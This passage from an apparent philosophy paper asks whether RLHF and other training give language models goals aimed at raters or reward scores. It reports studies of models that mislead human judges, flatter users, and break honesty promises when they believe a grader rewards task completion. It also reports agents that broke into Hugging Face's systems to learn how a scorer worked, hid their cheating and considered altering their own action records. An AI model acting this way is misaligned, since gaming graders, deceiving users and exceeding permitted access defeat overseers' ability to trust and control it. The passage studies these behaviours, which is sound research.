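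Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's contents may not line up with human concepts, and the same could be true of its goals. If a reward model gave high scores to some combination of accuracy, length and politeness that we have no word for, a goal shaped by those scores could be for that combination. Neither "truth" nor "approval" would then describe the goal exactly, just as neither "*Drosophila*" nor "insects" may describe exactly what the frog is after.

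### Automatic tests

Developers now also train models on tasks that a computer can mark. For a programming task, the computer runs the model's code on a set of tests and gives a reward of 1 if it passes them all and 0 if it doesn't. For a mathematics problem, it compares the model's final answer with a stored one. The formula for *p*\*, by which training favoured the wrong answer about the museum, applies here too. If the model writes a passing program 20% of the time and β is 0.5, training would raise this to 65%.

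When a model is trained on tests, the computer runs the model's program, and what the program does determines the score. People wrote the tests, but they don't have to form an opinion about each answer. This makes Cojocariu's objection much weaker, at least for programs, because the reward no longer depends on a rater's judgement of whether the code works. If training on tests gave a model a goal, there would be little reason to call the goal rater-directed.

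The target still needn't be a working program. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts any list of numbers, and the tests try it on three particular lists. A program that stores the three sorted lists and returns the right one each time will pass, although it can't sort anything else. Given the same test results, the update is the same whether or not the program really sorts. These tests are like a rater who doesn't check. If the computer instead generated thousands of new lists each time, the tests would be like a rater who does check, and a program would have to sort, or do something very close to it, to pass.

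When a mathematics problem is marked against a stored answer, we can imagine changing the marking but not the truth, because 17 × 24 can't be anything other than 408. If someone mistyped the stored answer as 480, training would reward 480. So training selects for a match with the stored answer, which is the correct answer only if the people or programs that prepared the problem got it right, as they usually do. A program that checks each step of a formal proof leaves less room for error. Unless the checker has a bug, it accepts only valid proofs, so validity and acceptance occur together as regularly as sugar and sweetness did in our imagined ancestral diet.

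Training can also reward changes in the physical world. In their 2026 summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss models that control robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language and records of movement together. They say that some of these models' internal states persist because they help the system choose actions that bring about a particular state of the world, which is the function of a directive state. If the reward depends on whether a cup ends up on a shelf, the target may be the cup's being on the shelf, and a goal with that target is plainly about the world. But if the reward comes from a camera system that can classify a picture of a cup as a cup, it is again unclear whether the goal is about the cup or about what the camera system detects.

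### AI graders

Many tasks, such as writing a tactful letter, have no automatic test, and paying people to judge every attempt is expensive. Developers therefore also use a second language model as a grader. It reads the response and written instructions about what to reward, then returns a score. People contribute by writing the instructions and by producing the text and ratings that shaped the grader. They did this before the response existed, so the response can't have been selected for its effects on them.

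The target of the writer's goal could still be something like a belief, such as a state that represents the letter as tactful, but only if the grader's internal states have content. Otherwise, the only candidates at this point in the chain are the grader's output and the properties of the letter that produce it. Under teleosemantics, we would have to settle what the grader's states are about before we could settle what the writer's goal is about, and any content those states have came from training of the same disputed kind.

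Graders also tend to make their mistakes consistently. Ten human raters will make different mistakes, and we saw that training nearly erases scattered errors. But a single grader that wrongly accepts that the museum opens on Mondays will do so every time, so training selects for the false answer. Developers can reduce the problem by using several graders or by letting a grader look things up. If a grader checks the museum's website, the museum's actual hours again help explain which answers are rewarded, provided that somebody keeps the website up to date.

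A single model may go through all of these kinds of training, with ratings for its tone, tests for its code and a grader for its letters. It might acquire separate goals with different targets. But suppose it acquired one goal that steered its work on every task. The goal would have persisted through some of the training because it helped the model convince raters, and through other parts because it helped the model pass tests. The one effect it had in all of the training was a high score. Shea requires an outcome to be robust, meaning that the system reaches it from many starting points and in many ways. This requirement would support the score as the goal's content more strongly here than it does for a model whose only rewards came from people.

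## Does the behaviour of trained models show goals aimed at their raters?

Suppose a waiter jokes with every table because joking has earned him tips over the years. He may joke to get tips, or he may joke out of habit, without thinking about tips. On an ordinary evening we can't tell which, because he does the same thing either way. We learn more when a customer obviously hates jokes, because a waiter who wants a tip will stop joking and one who jokes out of habit will carry on.

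A language model that flatters people raises the same problem. It may have a goal whose target is the reader's approval, or it may only have a habit of writing flattering text, with no internal state that represents approval. Pleasing raters could still be the habit's selected function, but the habit wouldn't be a goal, so it would have no target. We can try to tell the two apart by changing the circumstances, as Ward's view suggests.

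A model's behaviour is also evidence about its training. If a model becomes more convincing without becoming more accurate, its training probably rewarded being convincing. But on a selected-effects theory, behaviour alone can't determine what a goal is aimed at, as Millikan's verdict on the kimu showed.

### Convincing answers that are wrong

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether training on human ratings makes models correct more often or only makes them seem so. One small model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Another small model wrote programs for difficult coding problems. The researchers compared each model before and after reinforcement learning.

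Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The students could write their own tests and run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Task and source of the training reward | Change in approval | False approvals before | False approvals after |
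|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on the public's votes between chatbots | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

A judge gives a false approval when they accept a wrong output as correct. People approved the trained models' outputs more often, although the models had barely become more accurate. The students who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't being lazy.

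Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward that depended on whether the output was correct. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. The comparison comes close to running the counterfactual test as an experiment, because the tasks stayed the same while the cause of the reward changed. It is good evidence that the other rewards favoured outputs that seemed correct.

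The models' success at convincing judges doesn't show that they had come to aim at the judges' beliefs, because training in the programming task never favoured a program for convincing anyone. No person rated a program during that training. The reward came from the two simplest tests for each problem, which the researchers chose because people tend to check code with a few simple tests. The trained model's programs still convinced people. One passed every test the judges wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the judges' first test.

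Habits of writing, which a network could learn without representing a reader, would explain these results well. The trained model wrote tangled programs with few helper functions, so the students had to rely on tests instead of following the logic. On the questions, the trained model invented statistics and argued consistently for one side, while the earlier version sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. To test whether the trained model represents its reader, researchers could tell it that an expert with a large set of tests will check its program, and see whether it writes the program differently.

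Wen and colleagues examined the programming model's internal states with a type of probe that had almost perfectly recognised sabotaged code from a model deliberately trained to write it. On the programming model, it did little better than guessing. The model may have had no internal state marking its programs as faulty, but a probe designed for sabotage could also have missed such a state.

### Flattery

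In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, within days of releasing it. The update had made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It endorsed people's doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said the cause was too much attention to short-term feedback.

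OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Before the release, some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

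So a reward closer to users' approval probably produced a model that sought approval more, at least in its outward behaviour. But OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. We also can't tell from OpenAI's account whether the model represented its users' approval. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows how flattery could arise without the model representing anyone's approval. If raters tend to prefer responses that agree with the user, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly, and optimising against that reward model then makes agreement more common.

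Some sycophancy appears before models are trained on ratings. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models from five families, including versions that had only been pretrained. They gave each model multiple-choice questions, with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B". They also challenged the model's answers by asking whether it was sure.

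Whether a model changes its answer is a poor measure of a user's influence, because it also depends on how probable the original answer was. Suppose a pretrained model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.3, so the right answer leads by 2 to 1. After further training, the figures are 0.95 and 0.02, a lead of 47.5 to 1. If a user's claim divides the lead by seven in both cases, the first model switches to the wrong answer and the second still favours the right one by almost 7 to 1. Counting switches would suggest that the claim influenced only the first model. Yao and colleagues therefore measured the change in the lead as well as the switches.

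Every pretrained model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. In ordinary text, when a professor says the answer is B, the answer that follows is often B, so next-token loss would favour deference, and raters' approval isn't needed to explain it.

Pretrained models mostly kept their answers when somebody objected without offering a reason or an alternative. Every model with further training gave way more often than its pretrained version, however firmly it had held the answer. When the objection named another answer, most of the further-trained models abandoned firm answers as often as weak ones. A model trying to be accurate should give way less often when it has better grounds for its answer, so this result counts against a goal of truth. But wanting approval and having a habit of backing down could each lead a model to abandon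 firm and weak answers alike, so the result doesn't distinguish between them.

Some of the models that backed down had learned from example conversations but had not yet been trained on preferences, so raters' approval of their own answers can't explain why the habit persisted. The habit might still come indirectly from ratings, since developers sometimes use existing models to write the examples. The models in the study have only seven or eight billion weights and had to answer with a single letter, so the largest current models may behave differently in longer conversations.

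### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Researchers can also deliberately train a model to have the goal they want to detect. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to favour whatever reward models favour. Models like this are useful for testing detection methods because the researchers already know what the methods should find. *AuditBench* (2026) uses models with hidden behaviours to evaluate such methods.

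Deliberately building a model with such a disposition shows that a network can have one, but not how often ordinary training produces one. Selected-effects theorists have a further reason for caution, because an ordinary model that behaved in the same way wouldn't share the built model's unusual history. Any goals behind its behaviour might therefore have different targets.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar disposition in models that nobody had built to have it. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning, which aimed to make the model more capable and included no safety training.

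Their method resembles the case of the customer who hates jokes. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

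| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A simple habit of finishing tasks can't explain the last row, since the two copies had identical histories until they learned from different documents. The late model apparently had a state that represented what the grader rewards and influenced its choice. On a set of coding tasks, the tendency to follow the grader also rose during training. When the documents contrasted two authorities, neither a grader, the model's preferences between them changed comparatively little.

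The researchers used documents instead of describing the grader in the prompt because a capable model may recognise the prompt as a test. In one example, a model decided to side with the users because it expected graders to reward this. Judged by its behaviour alone, it would have seemed loyal to the users.

This result is much better evidence of a represented target than flattery is. But the grader in the documents was the automatic process that scores the model's outputs, so the target isn't a state of human raters. Of the possible RLHF-trained goals we compared, the reward score fits the result better than anyone's belief or approval does. Højmark and colleagues also don't try to distinguish a model that wants a grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. The size of the effect varied across tasks, so a model might follow its grader on coding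 problems but have only a habit of pleasing people in conversation.

The team also compared the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a version given extra training that rewarded it for cheating on tests. Changing the model's beliefs about the grader shifted the ordinary version's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and the other version's by 86. Training that rewarded one way of exploiting a grader seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in general.

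### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, examined the agents' messages to one another and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake, and they began looking for a way to make the automatic scorer give them a pass. METR concluded that their main motive for the attack seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, not stealing the answers.

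The agents had already found a way to produce the results the scorer required, but they wrongly believed it would also check whether they had obtained those results legitimately. According to METR, OpenAI hadn't set up this check, so the simpler method of cheating would have worked. It is hard to explain why the agents put so much effort into hiding their cheating from a check that didn't exist unless they had an inaccurate representation of the scorer.

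Some agents also considered altering the records of their own actions. In every such case that METR found, the reasons they gave concerned the automatic scorer, not human readers. As with o3, there is fairly good evidence that these agents represent a target, and it suggests that the target is not people.

The agents' goal wasn't simply a high score for themselves either. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would give the others useful information. A few of these agents had little chance of passing anyway, but METR also describes a general inclination to help their peers. A selected-effects theorist would need to know what training had rewarded before deciding what these agents' goals were about, and the investigation didn't cover how training produced the behaviour. The investigators also relied on AI systems to analyse much of the material, and they warn that these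 systems were often unreliable.

### Running past the coin

In a video game we can know exactly what training rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward was 10 points for touching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

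On one teleosemantic reading, the agent's goal is to get the coin, and it fails, because whatever internal state drives it to the right persisted by leading to the coin. A dispositional reading identifies the goal from what the agent now tends to do, so its goal is to reach the end of the level, and it succeeds.

The reward depended on the coin. If the researchers had removed the coin during training and left the rest of the level alone, reaching the end would have earned nothing. But they never did this, so an agent disposed to seek coins and an agent disposed to run right would have earned exactly the same rewards. As with sweetness and sugar, we can learn from the training history what running right was good for, but not which disposition the agent acquired.

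Teleosemanticists needn't all say the goal is the coin, either. On Dretske's rule it is, because touching the coin produced the reward. Papineau asks whether a failure is the state's own fault. When the researchers move the coin, the state still takes the agent to the right as it always did, but the level has changed. His rule therefore seems to favour reaching the end, or just moving right, as the goal. Kingsbury's treatment of sugarless candy suggests the same answer, since she blames the environment and not the craving.

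The coincidence is also a problem for the dispositional reading. Behaviour during training fits "get the coin", "reach the wall" and "move right" equally well, so we have to run further tests, and what we call the goal may change with each one. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the agents that reached it went straight through and kept moving right all 114 times, so on this reading their goal was not the end of the level.

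The agents also had a *critic*, which estimated future reward and guided the training of the component that chose actions. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. If we read goals from dispositions, the two components of one agent had different goals. Even "move right" is a simplification, because the agents missed the coin somewhat less often than they would have if they couldn't see it.

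The agent might also have had no goal at all, just a habit of pressing right. Langosco and colleagues propose testing for this by comparing how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it were following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability above 0.99 that a path to where the goal used to be was goal-directed, and about 0.07 for the path of an agent that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, but CoinRun agents at least steer around a variety of obstacles as they move right, which a fixed sequence of button presses couldn't do.

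A little variety in training makes the two readings agree. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going to it wherever it was. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins throughout the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. Agents that ignored the coin sometimes missed the reward in these levels, so training could favour those that looked for it.

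Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues is harder for the selected-effects view than CoinRun is. They rewarded agents for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents went to the gem 89% of the time. In training, the target had always been both yellow and a line, so the reward never distinguished colour from shape. We can't use what caused the reward to decide whether going to the gem was a mistake, unless we know whether the program would have rewarded reaching a red line. That case played no part in the agents' history. The agents presumably preferred colour because it was easier for the network to learn.

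### Reward as a cause and reward as a target

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues on general grounds that reinforcement learning will not usually produce agents that care mainly about reward. Reward makes the computations that led to a successful action more likely to occur again in the network. Suppose you go for pizza with friends, thinking that the company will be fun and the restaurant is close. The taste of the pizza is the reward, and it strengthens those thoughts, but it can't strengthen a thought about reward if you didn't have one.

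He applies this to an AI that puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button to reward it. Training strengthens whatever makes the AI notice rubbish and pick it up. If the AI later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself, but its training gives it no particular reason to, because wanting the button pressed never helped it succeed.

Turner gives two reasons why selecting agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that seek reward. First, evolution selected for reproductive success, but it produced people who care about many other things. Second, selection for reward is equally selection for anything that always goes along with it. If the only red object in a world is the one that earns the reward, agents that seek red objects will do as well as agents that seek reward. Sober would call this selection *of* red-seekers, not selection *for* redness,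 so Turner's wording conflates the two. His point about dispositions still holds, and the CoinRun agents are a good example of it.

The argument also applies to raters. Approval could strengthen a habit of agreeing with people without strengthening any thought about approval, just as the pizza strengthened the thought that the restaurant was near. If Turner is right, flattery alone should not persuade us that a model has a goal aimed at its raters.

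But he was mostly thinking about agents that begin training without a concept of reward, and he says he hadn't tried to analyse agents that start as pretrained language models. Such a model has read about rewards and graders before it receives its first reward, so it can have thoughts about its grader early on. Training can then strengthen those thoughts if they help it earn reward. This would explain why o3 followed its grader more as training continued. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a broader objection from the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for many reinforcement learning algorithms.

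Neither o3's broken promises nor the Hugging Face incident refutes Turner. For him, a reward optimiser is an agent that would reliably rather get reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting reward. When o3 broke its promises, it completed the task. Many of the Hugging Face agents had impossible tasks, so they couldn't have completed them honestly. In a closer case, a user asked o3 for an odd number, and o3 gave an even one because it saw that a grader would reward that. But Højmark and colleagues chose that example for display, and a single example can't show what a model does reliably.

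### What history explains

A teleosemanticist can accept most of what Turner says and still think that history fixes content. On this view, content explains why a system has its dispositions and what would count as an error. It isn't meant to predict what the system will do in conditions it has never met. Running right would look pointless to someone who saw only the levels with moved coins, but it makes sense once we know that running right used to lead to coins. And if the running was for getting coins, an agent that runs past one has failed at something, as a damaged pineal gland has, whereas on the dispositional reading it has done what it wanted.

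A critic could answer that the training history fully explains the behaviour, and that saying the agent has a goal of getting coins adds nothing. We can describe how the reward strengthened a tendency to run right without attributing any content to the agent. Attributing content does add a standard for when the agent has made an error, but part of the dispute is whether that standard belongs to the agent or only to us.

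A model's training history also has limits as a guide to its behaviour. Suppose two models are trained on the museum's hours, and both learn to answer that it opens on Mondays. One has learned to repeat the popular answer confidently, while the other has learned to work out what its reader believes and agree with it, and they earn the same rewards. When the museum's director, who knows that it is closed on Mondays, asks them both, the first model answers that it is open and the second that it is closed. We could not have predicted from the rewards which model would give which answer. To find out, we would have to change what the model believes about its reader, as Højmark and colleagues did with the grader, or look inside the network.

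The record still helps us decide which experiments to run. Someone who knows that the coin earned the reward and was always at the end of the level knows to try moving the coin. Someone who knows that raters rewarded answers they couldn't check knows to test the model with a reader who can check them.

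## Is gradient descent the right kind of selection?

Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, uses rocks on a beach to distinguish sorting from selection. Soft rocks wear down to sand while hard rocks last, so after enough time most of the rocks left are hard. They are there because they are hard, but their hardness isn't *for* anything. Sorting, like selection, removes some things and leaves others, but only selection gives the survivors functions. If training only sorts, or is neither sorting nor selection, it can't give a goal its content, however closely the goal fits what training rewarded.

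Kingsbury adapts her definition of selection from David Hull, Rodney Langman and Sigrid Glenn. Selection requires repeated cycles in which things produce copies of themselves, the copies vary, and the differences affect how many copies each one leaves. If rocks bred, and hard rocks had more offspring because they lasted longer, a rock's hardness could have a function.

### One network and no offspring

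Antelopes in a herd differ in their haemoglobin, and some leave more young than others. Training a language model involves no comparable population. Developers alter one set of weights, and each update overwrites the previous values. No network leaves more descendants than another, and it is hard to see what could be inherited, or by what.

Each version of the network might count as the offspring of the version before. Kingsbury says that a copy must share properties with its original, owe its existence to it, and have some of those properties because the original had them. The network after an update meets all three conditions, but Kingsbury treats them as necessary, not sufficient. The food someone eats this week also meets them if last week's food gave that person the energy to find it, and nobody thinks that one meal descends from another. Even if each version were the offspring of the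 last, the versions would not compete, because only one exists at a time.

A better reply is that the population may consist of something other than networks. A pigeon in a box with a button that releases food at first scratches, turns and pecks at everything, but over time it pecks the button more and more. There is only one pigeon, but it produces many pieces of behaviour, and the successful kind becomes more common. Kingsbury accepts that this sort of learning, called operant conditioning, may well be selection. *Learning and Selection Processes* (Artiga 2010) argues that it is, and that it gives animals new functions.

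But one peck doesn't seem to cause the next. Both come from the same state of the pigeon, as two red blood cells come from the same bone marrow without either producing the other. Kingsbury raises this worry, then weakens it by pointing out that a mother's heart doesn't directly produce her child's heart either, and hearts are the standard example of things with selected functions.

Justin Garson would drop the requirement that selection involve copying. In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, Garson (2016) says that a trait's function is the activity that contributed to its bearer's differential reproduction *or* differential retention within a population. Connections between brain cells are the usual example, since some last and others disappear without any of them reproducing. According to a review of *What Biological Functions Are and Why They Matter* in Notre Dame Philosophical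 Reviews, Garson's case doesn't depend on how closely such processes resemble evolution. He thinks the restriction to reproduction was always arbitrary.

Without that restriction, the rocks threaten to come back in. Garson's theory still requires a population, which Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, takes to be a collection of individuals that affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. Rocks that wear away independently don't form one. (Rocks that shelter or grind one another are a harder case, and Garson notes that several critics have attacked his appeal to populations.)

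Shea's notion of stabilisation, which Williams applies to both pretraining and RLHF, doesn't require a population, only that a disposition has lasted because of its results. The rocks aren't a counterexample to this either, because Shea also requires a system to reach an outcome from varied starting points by means of internal states that carry information, and rocks don't do that.

So a single network is a problem for Kingsbury's and Garson's definitions, unless we can find a population inside the network or among its outputs. It is not a problem for Shea's definition.

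### Answers as a population

We can treat the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers as the shares of different types in a population. Under one form of reinforcement learning, these shares change exactly as they would in a standard model of evolution.

Let answer *i* have score *z*ᵢ, probability *p*ᵢ and reward *r*ᵢ, and let *r̄* = Σ *p*ᵢ*r*ᵢ be the average reward. Because the probabilities come from the scores by the same exponential formula as in pretraining, an answer gains probability when its score rises faster than the average score does:

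d*p*ᵢ/d*t* = *p*ᵢ (d*z*ᵢ/d*t* − Σⱼ *p*ⱼ d*z*ⱼ/d*t*)

The slope of the average reward with respect to *z*ᵢ is *p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*). A plain *policy gradient* changes each score in proportion to this slope. The *natural* policy gradient first corrects for the fact that the same change in a score sometimes moves the probabilities a lot and sometimes hardly at all. It looks for score changes *u*ᵢ whose effect on the probabilities, *p*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ − *ū*), equals the slope, where *ū* is the average of the *u*ᵢ. The solution is *u*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ, apart from a constant that makes no difference. So each score rises at a rate equal to its answer's reward, and putting that into the first equation gives

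d*p*ᵢ/d*t* = *p*ᵢ (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)

Biologists call this the *replicator equation*, with fitness in place of reward. A type's share grows when its fitness is above average and shrinks when it is below.

Suppose the museum model now has three answers, and the raters most like being told to ring first. The average reward is 0.6 × 2 + 0.39 × 1 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.62.

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Rate of change | After a step of 0.5 |
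|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.60 | 2 | 0.60 × 0.38 = +0.228 | 0.714 |
| Closed | 0.39 | 1 | 0.39 × (−0.62) = −0.242 | 0.269 |
| Open, but ring first | 0.01 | 3 | 0.01 × 1.38 = +0.014 | 0.017 |

These answers form a population in Garson's sense, because each one's success depends on the others. A reward of 2 is above the average here, but it would fall below the average if the third answer became common. There is also something like inheritance, since later answers resemble a rewarded answer partly because it occurred.

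The match with evolution is exact only under the natural gradient. With the plain policy gradient, the same step lowers the probability of the third answer from 0.01 to about 0.0099, although that answer has the highest reward. Its score rises, but the score of "open" rises so much more that the third answer's probability falls. In the replicator equation, a type with above-average fitness never loses population share. Computing the natural gradient exactly would require a table with a row and a column for every weight, so developers of large models can only approximate it. The derivation also gives every answer its own score, whereas a real network uses the same weights for every question, so an update on a question about museums can change its answers about libraries.

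A goal isn't one of the answers, however, and the equation says nothing about the internal states that produce them.

### Changes that aren't blind

Genetic mutations arise whether or not they would be useful, and selection then keeps the useful ones. Gradient descent instead calculates which way to change each weight before it changes any of them. If the changes are already in the right direction, selection seems to have nothing left to do. Similarly, we explain a statue's shape by which pieces of stone the sculptor removed, not by saying that the remaining pieces outcompeted the rest.

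Goldstein and Levinstein call this the crucial disanalogy with natural selection but doubt that it matters to teleosemantics. They say that in both cases an optimisation process makes clear what the goal is and what would count as pursuing it normally or abnormally.

Their conclusion gets some support from the definition of selection, which doesn't mention blindness. One of Kingsbury's examples is a gardener who spends five years learning to grow tomatoes. She plants two varieties and drops the worse one, compares more and less acidic soil, and then adds nutrients to the more acidic soil. She makes educated guesses rather than random ones. Kingsbury does hesitate to call this process selection, but for a different reason. Once the gardener believes the winning hypothesis, it stops producing modified versions, so it survives without reproducing.

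Goldstein and Levinstein's reason is too broad, though. A student who wants the straight line that best fits a hundred points can find it in one step by solving an equation. That is optimisation with a clear goal, but the student never tries a line and keeps it because of how well it fits, so a selected-effects theorist has no history of selection to appeal to. If the slope of the line has a function, that is because of what the student wanted.

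An optimisation process also doesn't always determine what counts as normal. Carolyn Price pointed out that animals can learn the wrong thing, and Artiga illustrates this with two mice. Frederick eats aconite, which is poisonous, falls ill and avoids it from then on. Natasha eats blackberries one morning after acid rain has fallen on them, falls ill and avoids blackberries from then on, though they are the most nutritious fruit in her diet. The learning process ran the same way in both mice, so it can't be what makes Natasha's case a mistake. Price concludes that the standard comes from what natural selection designed the learning mechanism to do. Artiga accepts this but holds that some learning also creates new functions.

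The museum model is in Natasha's position when raters teach it that the museum opens on Mondays. If training alone fixes its functions, the model is doing what it should. To say that the training went wrong, we would need a standard for the training procedure.

A mathematical result gives a better answer to the worry about blindness. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a procedure that changes a network blindly. It adds a small random number to every weight and recomputes the loss. It keeps the change if the loss hasn't risen. If the loss has risen, it keeps the change with a probability that falls as the increase gets larger, and otherwise restores the old weights. In the limit of very small changes, the weights move as they would under gradient descent with added noise. Averaging over many runs from the same starting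 point removes the noise and leaves gradient descent.

An example with one weight shows why. Suppose that raising the weight by 1 would raise the loss by 2, that each mutation is equally likely to be +0.1 or −0.1, and that the procedure keeps a change that raises the loss by *d* with probability exp(−*d*). It always keeps the downward mutation. The upward one raises the loss by 0.2, so the procedure keeps it with probability exp(−0.2), or about 0.82. The average change is 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.1, or about −0.009. In the formula from Whitelam and colleagues, the learning rate is βσ²/2, where σ is the size of a typical mutation and β measures how strictly the procedure rejects harmful ones. Here β is 1 and σ is 0.1, so the learning rate is 0.005. With a slope of 2, gradient descent changes the weight by −0.005 × 2 = −0.01. The two results differ slightly because the formula is exact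 only for vanishingly small mutations.

The procedure needs only a single network, so it is also relevant to gradient descent's lack of a population. Each mutant competes only with the version it would replace. Whitelam and colleagues also found the match in simulations with mutations of ordinary size, in both shallow and deep networks. The match doesn't extend to more elaborate forms of artificial evolution, such as those with communicating populations of networks. The proof also assumes a fixed loss, whereas real training uses a different batch of text for each update.

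So whether the changes are blind makes no difference, on average, to where the weights end up. But a selected-effects theorist can't conclude that the two processes give the same functions, because on their theory functions depend on history. Swampman has the same brain as an ordinary person, but its parts have no functions because they were never selected. The histories differ here too, since the random procedure makes each change and measures its effect on the loss, and gradient descent doesn't.

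### Slopes and results

A selected effect is something that a trait actually did, whereas the gradient used in an update measures how the loss *would* change if a weight were slightly different, and it is computed without trying the different weight.

Gradient descent can give a state influence over a prediction that the state has never helped to make. Suppose that an internal state becomes active whenever the network reads "Poland", but its connection to the score for "Warsaw" has a strength of zero, so it has no effect on the prediction. If the state's activity is 0.5 and the network gives "Warsaw", the correct next word, a probability of 0.7, the slope of the loss with respect to the connection's strength is 0.5 × (0.7 − 1) = −0.15. A step of size 1 then strengthens the connection by 0.15, and the state begins to help predict "Warsaw".

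But on every theory of selected effects, a trait's function depends on why the trait persisted, not on how it first appeared. The first antelope with the altered haemoglobin got it from a mutation, and the alteration had no function yet. Once the connection exists, it lowers the loss on texts about Poland. Updates on other topics disturb it, and many training procedures also shrink every weight a little at each step (*weight decay*). When the connection weakens, the network makes worse predictions about Poland, and the next text on the subject leads to an update that strengthens the connection again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about evolution, where selection for a trait continues after every animal has it, as long as selection weeds out harmful mutations as they arise.

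The update that restores the connection also comes from a slope, but it responds to errors that actually occurred because the connection had weakened. That seems enough for Shea's purposes, since the connection's results helped keep it in place. A connection that a network gained from a single text and never used again would have no such history.

Reinforcement learning needs less defence on this point. The model writes an answer and receives a reward, and the procedure then calculates a gradient only to find which weights would make that answer more likely. The reward determines how good the answer was, without any calculation about changes that nobody made. If the museum model never happens to write "open, but ring first", that answer gets no reward, however much the raters would have liked it. Pretraining, by contrast, makes the recorded token more likely even if the network would never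 have written it.

### Everything changes at once

The most important objection for goals is that training never tests an internal state by itself. An update changes billions of weights together, and each weight contributes to many different states. If the network then performs better, the improvement is due to the whole update. Selection for one particular goal would then be only our interpretation of a change to the whole network.

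Evolution also keeps or discards whole animals, so an antelope's haemoglobin survives along with its hooves. Biologists can still say what the haemoglobin was selected for, because antelopes that differed in it fared differently. Gradient descent is more discriminating in one way, because it computes a separate slope for each weight. If a weight made no difference, and would still have made none after a slight change, the loss doesn't alter it.

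A goal is made up of many weights, however, and a whole doesn't have a function just because its parts do. Kingsbury imagines a blade, a cog and a handle that fall off other devices and happen to come together as something that opens cans. Each part keeps its old function, but the assembled object has none. Likewise, even if a billion weights each had a function, that wouldn't give one to the goal they make up. For the goal to have a function, training must have kept it, or the mechanism behind it, because of what it did.

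In a simplified network we can see how this might happen. Suppose that a mechanism affects the prediction through two connections, one of strength *a* that produces an internal state and one of strength *b* that uses it. The mechanism's influence is *s* = *ab*. Let *g* be the rate at which the loss would fall if that influence grew. Gradient descent then changes *a* at the rate *gb* and *b* at the rate *ga*, so it strengthens the producer only as far as something already uses what it produces, and the other way round. Millikan's theory requires a producer and a consumer that selection has fitted to each other, and this is a small example of such fitting. If the two connections are equally strong, the influence grows at the rate

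d*s*/d*t* = *g*(*a*² + *b*²) = 2*gs*

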